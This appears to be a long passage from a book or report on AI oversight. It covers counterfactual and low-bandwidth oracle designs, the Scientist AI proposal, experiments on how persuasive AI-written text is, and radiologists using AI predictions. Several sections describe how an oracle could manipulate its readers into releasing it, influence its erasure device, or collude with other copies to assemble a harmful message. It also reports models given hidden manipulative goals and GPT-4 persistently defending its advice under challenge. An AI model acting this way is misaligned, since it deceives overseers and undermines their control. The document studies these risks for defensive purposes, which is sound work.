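If *m* is the expected value of *F*, the expected score is the height at *m* of the curve's tangent at *o*. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*, so the expected score is highest when *o* equals *m*. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term the oracle cannot influence.

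The oracle's expected reward has two parts:

P(*E*) × (expected score given *E*) + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0.

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, even if the answer talks them into releasing the system. When the answer is erased, nobody reads it, so it can't change *F*. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of *F* given *E*, which is a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

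This design writes the commitment into the reward, so it doesn't depend on the oracle believing a promise, but it does require an automatic grader that resists manipulation and a random device that the oracle can't influence. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer can only lose points and an answer that people read loses none, so an oracle that could influence the device would earn the most by making sure people always read its answers.

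### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see the forecast, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes.

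Company 20 makes 6 if nobody sees a forecast, so the trained oracle answers 6. Once people have read that, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecaster rewarded for being right in public needs a number *q* that comes true when published:

*q* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *q*, which gives *q* = 10.5.

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
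| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes, but not in the episodes where people read the answer. If questions are spread evenly over the companies, the formula gives an average squared error of about 19 in the episodes where the answer was read, a typical miss of more than 4, because the forecast does not allow for its own effect.

A reader who knows the formula can't simply publish a correction. If she announces 7.8, the profit rises to about 8.9. If she then announces 8.9, it rises again, and her corrections gradually approach 10.5. The oracle's answer of 6 is most useful to someone who keeps it to herself and whose own actions hardly affect the company.

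A forecaster can also reach 10.5 without any plan to influence anyone. If engineers keep retraining it on the profits that follow its published forecasts, each round moves its forecast closer to that number. This is harmless here because the company makes more money and the forecast is right. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a harmful case, in which a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system receives full reward for accuracy.

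A forecaster may even score better by causing the collapse. Suppose a company would normally make either 8 or 12, with equal chances, but a forecast of 0 would ruin it. A forecast of 10 has an average squared error of 4, while a forecast of 0 has no error because the bankrupt company would make 0. A forecaster retrained on past results would keep predicting 10, but one that learned by trial and error to maximise its public score could find that 0 scores better. The counterfactual oracle has no such incentive because ruining the company adds nothing to its reward.

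### What erasure costs

At an erasure rate of 1 in 100, an average of one warning in a hundred is never read. If each warning would save $1 million, erasure costs an average of $10,000 per question that warrants one. A filter that exempted alarming answers from erasure would break the design. Alarming answers would then always earn 0 and ordinary ones would sometimes lose points, so the oracle would do best by always sounding the alarm.

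The oracle learns slowly because it learns only from erased episodes. If 1 per cent of episodes are erased, collecting 500 erased episodes takes about 50,000 questions. A higher rate would speed up learning but lose more answers. Engineers can recover some of the loss by grouping many questions under one erasure and adding up the scores. They can also ask for more than a single average, using a scoring rule that rewards the oracle for naming the most likely outcome and its probability, such as "outcome B, 60 per cent".

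A more serious restriction is that a machine has to be able to score the answer, and no scoring rule exists for a sixty-page argument. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question elicits a useful answer only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and feeds the result to the grader. Similarly, if the overseer deciding whether to drop the approval step asked "Is it safe to drop it?", her company would have to drop it after some erasures and count the damage to score the answer. She could more safely ask how many of next month's changes will fail a fixed set of tests.

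The design also requires that staff not ask again after an erasure. Suppose that whenever an answer about company 20 is erased, they ask another copy of the oracle, and continue until they have a forecast to publish. An erased answer then no longer describes a world without forecasts, because some other copy's forecast reaches the public. Each copy does best by answering 4.2 plus 0.6 times whatever the other copies answer. Identical copies that all do this end up at 10.5, so the forecast is self-fulfilling again, even though each copy earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

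A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it does not help a finance director who wants to know how the market will react to her announcement, but it is the right kind of forecast for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would lose reward every time its warning worked. The counterfactual oracle can report that a server will fail next week, and it loses no reward if engineers replace the server and the prediction proves false.

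### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of permitted answers, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, designers can estimate how long a message would have to be to do harm, and permit only shorter ones. People read every answer, and the system may still have a motive to manipulate them, but the limits on its answers leave it very little ability to do so.

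The reward can depend on what happens after people act on the answer. If the oracle has to pick from a list of ten shares the one that will do best over the next week, it might earn 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced amounts in between. The design also suits questions that can't be scored automatically, such as which of several research projects to fund. The funder backs the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, and the reward depends on how much better the recommended project turns out, which people may judge by taste. This gives the oracle some reason to pick whatever will impress the judges, but it can only try to impress them by choosing an item on the list.

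Since people read the answers, self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on which answer the oracle gives. Suppose that being named attracts buyers and adds 3 percentage points to a share's return. If the leading shares would otherwise return 9 and 5 per cent, naming the weaker one lifts it only to 8, so only the true leader earns full reward. If they would return 9 and 7, naming the weaker one lifts it to 10 and makes it the winner, so the oracle's answer would determine the outcome rather than predict it.

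Answers that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask Oracle A for one half of the answer and Oracle B for the other. This works if they can check A's half before they consult B, because they can reward A, shut it down and start afresh. If they can judge the halves only after joining them, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both benefit when somebody reads the whole. Nobody has checked the 1,024 possible combined answers, only the list of 32 that the designers started with.

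Consulting one oracle repeatedly raises the same problem if its reward depends on more than the next answer. An overseer who asks one 5-bit question every working day receives about 1,250 bits a year, enough to encode about 150 characters of text. Each question therefore has to be a separate episode, so that nothing that happens later affects the oracle's reward.

Short answers are safe only if no single answer can do the damage, so the overseer can't safely ask the system to make her actual decision. If she asks whether to drop the approval step and acts on the reply, a "yes" is enough to remove it. Narrow channels work better when something other than the answer shows that it is correct, as when a machine checks a proof and reports only that it is valid.

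### Arrows from the answer to the reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to compare such designs. A square stands for a decision the system makes, a diamond for its reward, a circle for a fact about the world, and an arrow for an influence. If a path of arrows leads from the system's answer, through the state of the world, to its reward, the system has the ability and an incentive to change the world with its answer.

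In ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known correct answers, no path leads from the system's answer through the world to its reward. The label on a photograph, for example, stays the same whatever the system replies. A share-price forecaster does have such a path if engineers score it after traders have seen its forecast. The diagram for the counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward comes only from the copy without readers, so no path leads from the answer through the readers' world to the reward.

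A diagram like this makes assumptions easy to find, but it can't show that they are true. If a technician reads an erased answer and mentions it to a trader, the answer has an effect that the diagram leaves out. The method also treats the system as a rational maximiser of its reward. Everitt and colleagues note that it does not reveal problems such as limited reasoning or inputs designed to fool the system.

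In Holtman's design, the erasure happens only in the oracle's model of the world. The oracle models a world in which people see only a blank screen, works out which answer would best predict events there, and shows that answer to its real users. Because the real users always see the answer, they don't miss any warnings it contains or have to wait for a random draw.

The system has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no such cases. Random erasures provided examples. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received answers to other questions, from which they learned nothing about the present one. This is reasonable for unrelated topics, but investors can learn something about a bank's competitors from a forecast about that bank. Without real erasures, the engineers also can't check whether the model of the unread world is right. They could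 keep a few erasures for that purpose and accept the occasional lost answer. Holtman's design also shares the weakness involving second oracles, since the people in the model might respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

### Harm without a motive

One arrow remains in the counterfactual oracle's diagram, from the answer to the world in which people read it. Company 20 still makes 7.8 instead of 6. The design removes a reason to choose an answer for its effects, but the answer still has effects, and some may be bad.

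These designs do not make dangerous content any less dangerous. If the overseer asks for the most likely cause of next month's failures, an honest answer might identify a flaw that criminals could exploit. Even when an answer is erased, the grader has to keep a copy until the result comes in, perhaps for months.

The design also doesn't stop a reader from becoming overconfident after reading a forecast, even if the system has no incentive to influence her decision. The risk is probably lower than with a text written to persuade her, but an oracle early in its training will also give confident wrong answers.

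If the oracle gives reasons along with its number but is graded only on the number, the reward favours neither honest reasons nor manipulative ones. A model already trained to please its readers may therefore keep tailoring its reasons to please them. The guarantee covers only what the scoring rule measures, so it is safest to ask for the number alone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume an oracle that maximises the reward they define. Training could instead produce a network with some other aim that happened to earn good scores, and that aim might well include being released.

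### Predictors trained on a fixed record

The counterfactual oracle needs erasures to produce outcomes that its answers did not influence. The past provides such outcomes without erasures, because a system can't have influenced anything that happened before it existed. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" builds on this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a question-answering system that forms causal theories to explain its data and uses them to calculate how probable an answer is. It has no lasting goals and can only calculate probabilities. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as restricting what the system can do and how far it pursues goals, while leaving its intelligence free to grow.

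Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work this out formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and contrast it with common training methods. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives, and one that learns from people's approval earns reward for its effect on the people who judge it. Training on approval is nearly the reverse of the counterfactual oracle, since only the answers people read earn reward.

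Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The system, which they call the Predictor, learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in the process may reward, rank or select a version of it because of what its released answers bring about. This also rules out indirect selection, such as saving several versions, publishing forecasts from each and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. Results observed after release may enter the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records.

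The data also separate facts from claims. Most text is recorded as something a certain person asserted on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the assertion is true. A persuasive essay is therefore evidence about its writer rather than an example to imitate.

The proposal keeps the cut between the reward and the effects of the answer, and drops both the random erasures and the forecast of an unread world. A released forecast should instead remain correct after people have seen it. If Q(*y* | publish *q*) is the Predictor's probability for an event *y* once it has taken account of releasing the forecast *q*, the rule is

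*q* = Q(*y* | publish *q*).

The same rule, applied to company 20's profit, would select 10.5, the figure the counterfactual oracle avoids. Bengio and colleagues' design differs from a forecaster chasing a public score in who chooses when several forecasts would come true, as both 10 and 0 would for the company that a forecast of 0 would ruin. In their design, a surrounding program, the scaffold, makes the choice and has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

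The rule handles warnings less well. Suppose a pump has an 80 per cent chance of failing if nobody services it and a 10 per cent chance if engineers do, and they service it only when the published forecast is at least 50 per cent. No forecast would remain accurate once published. Publishing 80 per cent prompts the engineers to service the pump, which lowers the risk to 10 per cent, while publishing 10 per cent leaves it unserviced and the risk at 80 per cent. For such cases the paper allows the scaffold to release the forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch. Here that is just under 50 per cent, so the engineers don't service the pump. A counterfactual oracle would answer 80 per cent, and they would service it. Operators could avoid this problem by asking how likely the pump is to fail if the system releases no forecast, since the Predictor has to be able to reason about the effects of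 its own releases.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the design also addresses some of the harm that text can do without a motive behind it. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of specified harms, compared with releasing nothing. If the increase is above a threshold, the user receives only a notice that there is no prediction. This can stop a dangerous recipe if someone has specified the harm and the Predictor's estimate is good.

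Bengio and colleagues use a theorem to address the gap between reward and aim. Let R be the largest share that would be dangerous among randomly initialised predictors with any given level of error, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

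The inequality is proved, but the values of R and C are unknown. The argument for a small R is that a disaster that can't happen by chance would require many wrong safety estimates that fit together, and random errors seldom do. The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, and the size of the guarantee depends entirely on them. The paper also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, data chosen to steer the system, and interactions between several Predictors. It states what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

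In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio suggests using such a system as a guardrail for other AI agents, by asking it whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting the action if so. The overseer could then leave the sixty-page report unread and ask the Predictor how likely an incident is if she drops the approval step. The estimate would come from a system that gains nothing from her decision. If she wanted to know the basis for the estimate, the Predictor could list the statements it had relied on, and she would again have to decide how much of an AI system's reasoning to read.

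## Experiments on how far AI text changes minds

An overseer who asks to see a system's reasoning needs a rough estimate of the probability that the text will mislead her. This probability, *e* in the rule for when reading is worthwhile, depends partly on how persuasive AI-written text is. Researchers have measured this in randomised experiments. In most of them, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI system or read something it wrote, and rate the statement again. A control group does something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, in points on the scale.

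### Frontier models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. Three of the experiments were on British policy questions and one was on giving to charity. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the policy experiments they were instructed to persuade by providing information. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

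| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their effect was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

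The AI seems to lead because it writes more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

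A sixty-page report can contain far more claims than any of these conversations. The overseer can set a page limit, but the experiment suggests that this would help only partly, since the restricted AI still moved people by roughly 10 points.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants in the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. In the charity experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p and talking to a canvasser by 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. An overseer could avoid most of the effect by waiting months to decide. If she decides on the afternoon she reads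 the report, she is under its full effect, and she can't always undo an approval when her opinion drifts back.

### What makes the text persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments on which features of an AI system make it persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy they tried.

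The same instruction made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of the claims made under that combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims, since a model told to use made-up information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. Removing every false sentence from a report might therefore leave most of its persuasive effect in place.

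A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was about 70 per cent as persuasive as a conversation with the same model. About 40 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, so a short cooling-off period would only partly protect an overseer.

The evidence on tailoring text to its reader is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of the debaters personal details about their opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4 per cent when it had those details. That figure excludes ties and compares GPT-4 with human debaters who had no such details. Writers often also quote an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of persuasion, which is the same result in another form, because 64.4 to 35.6 is 1.81 to 1.

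In the much larger 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than half a point on average, and one of their methods gave the model the participant's stated reasons for her view. This is some reassurance for an overseer whose system has written replies to her earlier objections, although a political opinion typed into a survey gives a model much less to work with than months of meetings.

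### Voters, investors and patients

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and models in the other two countries moved opposition voters about 10 points. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

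Newer models also persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) assigned 12,988 Americans to an AI chat, a political video or a control condition. The chats raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real advocate's video. The comparison favours the AI, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat contained about 600 words from the model. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing models to use facts did not always make them more persuasive, and the instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

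Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied persuasion about investments and food supplements as well as policy. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards one of two investment funds or supplements, and tested it on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read cards slanted the same way. The model changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investments, and it led more people to stake a small bonus on their investment choice. The results for supplements were mixed, and on one measure the cards did better than one version of the model.

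One version was told to use manipulative tactics, while the other was given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. On policy questions, an automated judge found signs of manipulation in 30 per cent of the first version's replies and 9 per cent of the second's, yet the two were about equally persuasive. An overseer could check a report for threats, flattery or false urgency, find none, and still be steered by it.

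*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) supports a more cautious conclusion than these results. It found no consistent difference between models and human persuaders, and wide variation between studies. It covered older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the 2026 experiments supersede it on how AI compares with skilled people. Like the newer work, it found that interactive formats persuade more than single messages.

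### Questions with a right answer

A participant who changes her mind about immigration policy may have been misled or may have learned something. To tell which, an experiment needs questions with right answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each question had two answers, and quiz takers earned money for choosing the right one. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful.

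| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| A paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Honest advice from Claude raised their score by 12.2 points, and deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1. With equal amounts of each, they averaged slightly below their score with no adviser. Listening to Claude improved accuracy only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55 per cent of the time.

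Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank with experience. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a person, and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6 per cent. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3.

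This is good news for an overseer, but only if she notices when the system is misleading her. The quiz takers could spot bad advice because they already knew some of the answers and because half of the advice was wrong. If a system were right in ninety-nine reports and misleading in the hundredth, its reader would have almost no chance to become suspicious.

### Readers whose task is to check

An overseer's job, unlike that of most participants in these experiments, is to find out whether the AI is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people that task in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve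 the problem.

Palod and colleagues asked groups of 25 people to judge whether a model's answers were right, with eight problems per person. Readers who saw only the answer accepted it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who also saw an argument for it and 64.5 per cent for those who saw the model's full written reasoning. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. However, readers who saw only the answer also judged correctly least often, at 54 per cent, compared with 60 per cent both for readers of the full reasoning and for readers who saw arguments for and against the answer. With so few people and problems, differences of this size could easily be chance.

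The nearest evidence on professional overseers comes from a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4 to help decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions by asking for justification or pointing out inconsistencies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which probably includes those who never challenged the model.

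GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation, and it argued harder the more a consultant pressed. It first added supporting figures. If the consultant persisted, it apologised and offered reassurance, and later it drew on a wider range of arguments, but it kept its original conclusion. Each question produced more advocacy, so the consultants who asked the most hard questions, as conscientious reviewers normally do, read the most advocacy.

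Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which goes further than the evidence in these accounts. They include no comparison with consultants who checked the answer by other means, and no figure for how often someone challenged the model and then accepted a wrong recommendation. The log would look similar if the model had been right and had backed up its answer when asked. Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case had a correct answer. The study therefore shows that questioning a model can produce more argument instead of a correction, but not how often professionals give in.

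Even so, it supports a compromise between reading and not reading. The overseer can read the finished report and, rather than question the AI about it, check the test logs or ask a colleague. Walsh reports similar advice from the researchers, who want employees to check facts outside the chat. The finding that a fixed message persuades less than a conversation also supports this policy.

### Is persuasion far beyond human ability possible?

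People use "superhuman persuasion" for two claims. The modest one is that AI can beat the best human persuaders in a fair contest. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, discusses the results of Hackenburg and colleagues under the heading "superpersuasion", and the evidence supports using the word in this sense for typed conversations between strangers. The stronger claim is that a system could talk almost any reader, including a wary expert, into a decision she would have rejected beforehand. No experiment has tested the stronger claim, because none has used a system far more persuasive than human persuaders.

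*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defends the stronger claim with an analogy. An intelligent adult can convince a child to act against the child's own interests, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to do the same to adults. The analogy shows that a large gap in ability can produce this kind of influence, but a child seldom has safeguards such as colleagues to consult or a rule that two people must sign. Some evidence also suggests that persuasion improves with general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how capable models were and how often they shifted people's opinions.

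*slightly super persuasion will do* suggests the main counterargument, which is that humans have long been under evolutionary pressure to persuade one another but not to do mathematics, so AI should surpass them at persuasion much later than at mathematics. Its author already had doubts about this, and the 2026 experiments weaken it further. But the AI's lead disappeared when it wrote at human speed, which suggests that it won by writing more rather than by better understanding what moves people. That advantage is limited by how much text a reader can take in.

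Sceptics can also point to diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. They also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. According to an article from Bocconi University, small models in one study were already as persuasive as humans in single messages. The article suggests that the limit on persuasion is now known, but adds that tailoring or conversation might raise it.

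Training models to persuade might get round these limits. Practice on real people is expensive, which should slow such training, but Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 recorded conversations instead. They trained a model to predict which of several replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

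For oversight, the most important argument is that an AI could mislead people without extraordinary rhetoric. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* objects to picturing the AI as a salesman, because people will usually have good reason to believe a capable system, and distrusting it will slow them down. The danger it describes is that they won't notice when one piece of the system's work is slanted, or won't look into it if they do. The quiz supports part of this, because readers became sceptical only after catching the model out. An ordinary, well-written report could mislead an overseer who trusts a system because of its excellent record. The experiments with strangers provide little evidence of how often that would happen, because strangers have no such record to go on.

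### Why the effects do not give a value for *e*

An average shift in confidence does not show how many readers were misled, which in the earlier example meant going from a sound 67 per cent confidence to more than 90. An effect of 14 points therefore does not imply a 14 per cent chance of being misled, which would be almost exactly that example's limit of 1/7. Suppose the writing raises readers' confidence by 14 points on average. If it adds 14 points for everyone, they all stop at 81 per cent, nobody chooses full release, and *e* is 0. If it adds 28 points for half of them and nothing for the rest, half reach 95 per cent, and *e* is 1/2.

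The quiz comes closer to measuring the right quantity because it counts wrong answers. Deceptive advice from Claude lowered the share of correct answers from 70.2 per cent to 55.1, so it misled at least 15.1 of every 70.2 people who would have been right, or about 22 per cent. That is the chance of being misled by a text that argues for a falsehood, and the overseer doesn't know whether her report does. If her *e* were 22 per cent, she should not read the report, but if one report in ten were deceptive, her overall chance of being misled would be about 2 per cent and she should read it. Persuasion experiments can't measure the share of deceptive reports, because the researchers set that share themselves.

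The 22 per cent figure also does not carry over from a quiz to an approval decision. The participants were members of the public with a small sum at stake and a few minutes to think. A trained reviewer who had days to decide and could lose her job might be much harder to mislead. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points instead of 7.0, but knowing about a political issue is different from knowing how to audit software. The reviewer would also know that she was reading an AI's work, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

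Other differences raise *e*. The overseer may read the same system's work every day for years, she may be tired or behind schedule, and the system may have more information about her company than she does. Nobody has measured whether these differences outweigh the benefits of training and time.

A company could test its own reviewers on past proposals whose outcomes are known. A model would write the strongest case for each proposal. Some reviewers would decide after reading that case, and others would decide from the test results alone. The difference in how often the two groups approved bad proposals would show how often the model's text misleads reviewers. Most of the proposals would have to be good, as in real work, because reviewers who expected half the reports to be misleading would read more carefully than they normally do.

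## Experiments on whether seeing AI output improves decisions

A company that tested its reviewers with one-sided reports would learn how often such reports mislead them, but not what they lose by leaving an honest report unread. Economists have measured that loss in experiments with AI systems that give a probability without arguing for a conclusion. The researchers vary whether people see the probability. It is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the cases to which the AI assigns 70 per cent turn out to be positive.

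### Radiologists with and without an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients from Stanford University's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

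Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to help them forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

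By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's probability with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them, so each probability contained information the other lacked.

Yet seeing the AI's prediction did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It did influence them, narrowing the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18 per cent, and they took about 4 per cent longer over each patient. The clinical history did help, cutting their average error by 4 per cent.

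The average showed no change because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better after seeing the prediction, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. Too few patients had very high AI probabilities to measure the effect there. Good's theorem rules out such losses for a reader who updates correctly, so these radiologists must have been making mistakes.

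### Why only one of their errors does harm

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two errors radiologists made when combining the AI's prediction with their own reading. The radiologists gave the prediction only about a quarter of its proper weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Underweighting an AI's evidence can waste some of its value, but it can't make a reader worse off than if she had not looked. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent and the AI's evidence should raise it to 70. If she gives the evidence a quarter of its proper weight, she gets to about 40. If she orders a follow-up only above 50 per cent, she wrongly orders none, as she would have without the AI. If the evidence is strong enough to take her past 50 despite the underweighting, she is right to order one, for the same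 reason that a uniformly sceptical reader is safe from a persuader. A reader who gives the AI too much weight, however, can end up worse off than if she had not looked.

A radiologist who treats an AI's prediction as independent of her own reading can revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have the disease. She sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 45 per cent, while the AI reports 30 per cent for the same image. The AI usually reports a higher figure for this kind of shadow, so she should lower her estimate slightly. But if she treats the prediction as independent, she compares its 30 per cent with the 20 per cent of patients who have the disease and counts it as further evidence of illness. Her odds of 0.82 to 1 rise by a factor of 1.7, which brings her probability to 58 per cent. She then orders a follow-up that she would not have ordered without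 seeing the prediction.

If she gave the AI a quarter of the weight, her estimate would rise only to 48 per cent, which is still the wrong direction but would not change her decision. Underweighting the AI can therefore limit the damage from treating its evidence as independent of her own. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without also teaching them how its evidence overlaps with theirs, could make their decisions worse.

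The results fit this account. In 22.5 per cent of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would update in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1 per cent, she would update in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, she would update in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common they are, these changes almost cancel out.

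Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs so much that the cost of a radiologist's time hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. If radiologists updated their beliefs correctly after seeing the prediction, they would do better with it in many more cases.

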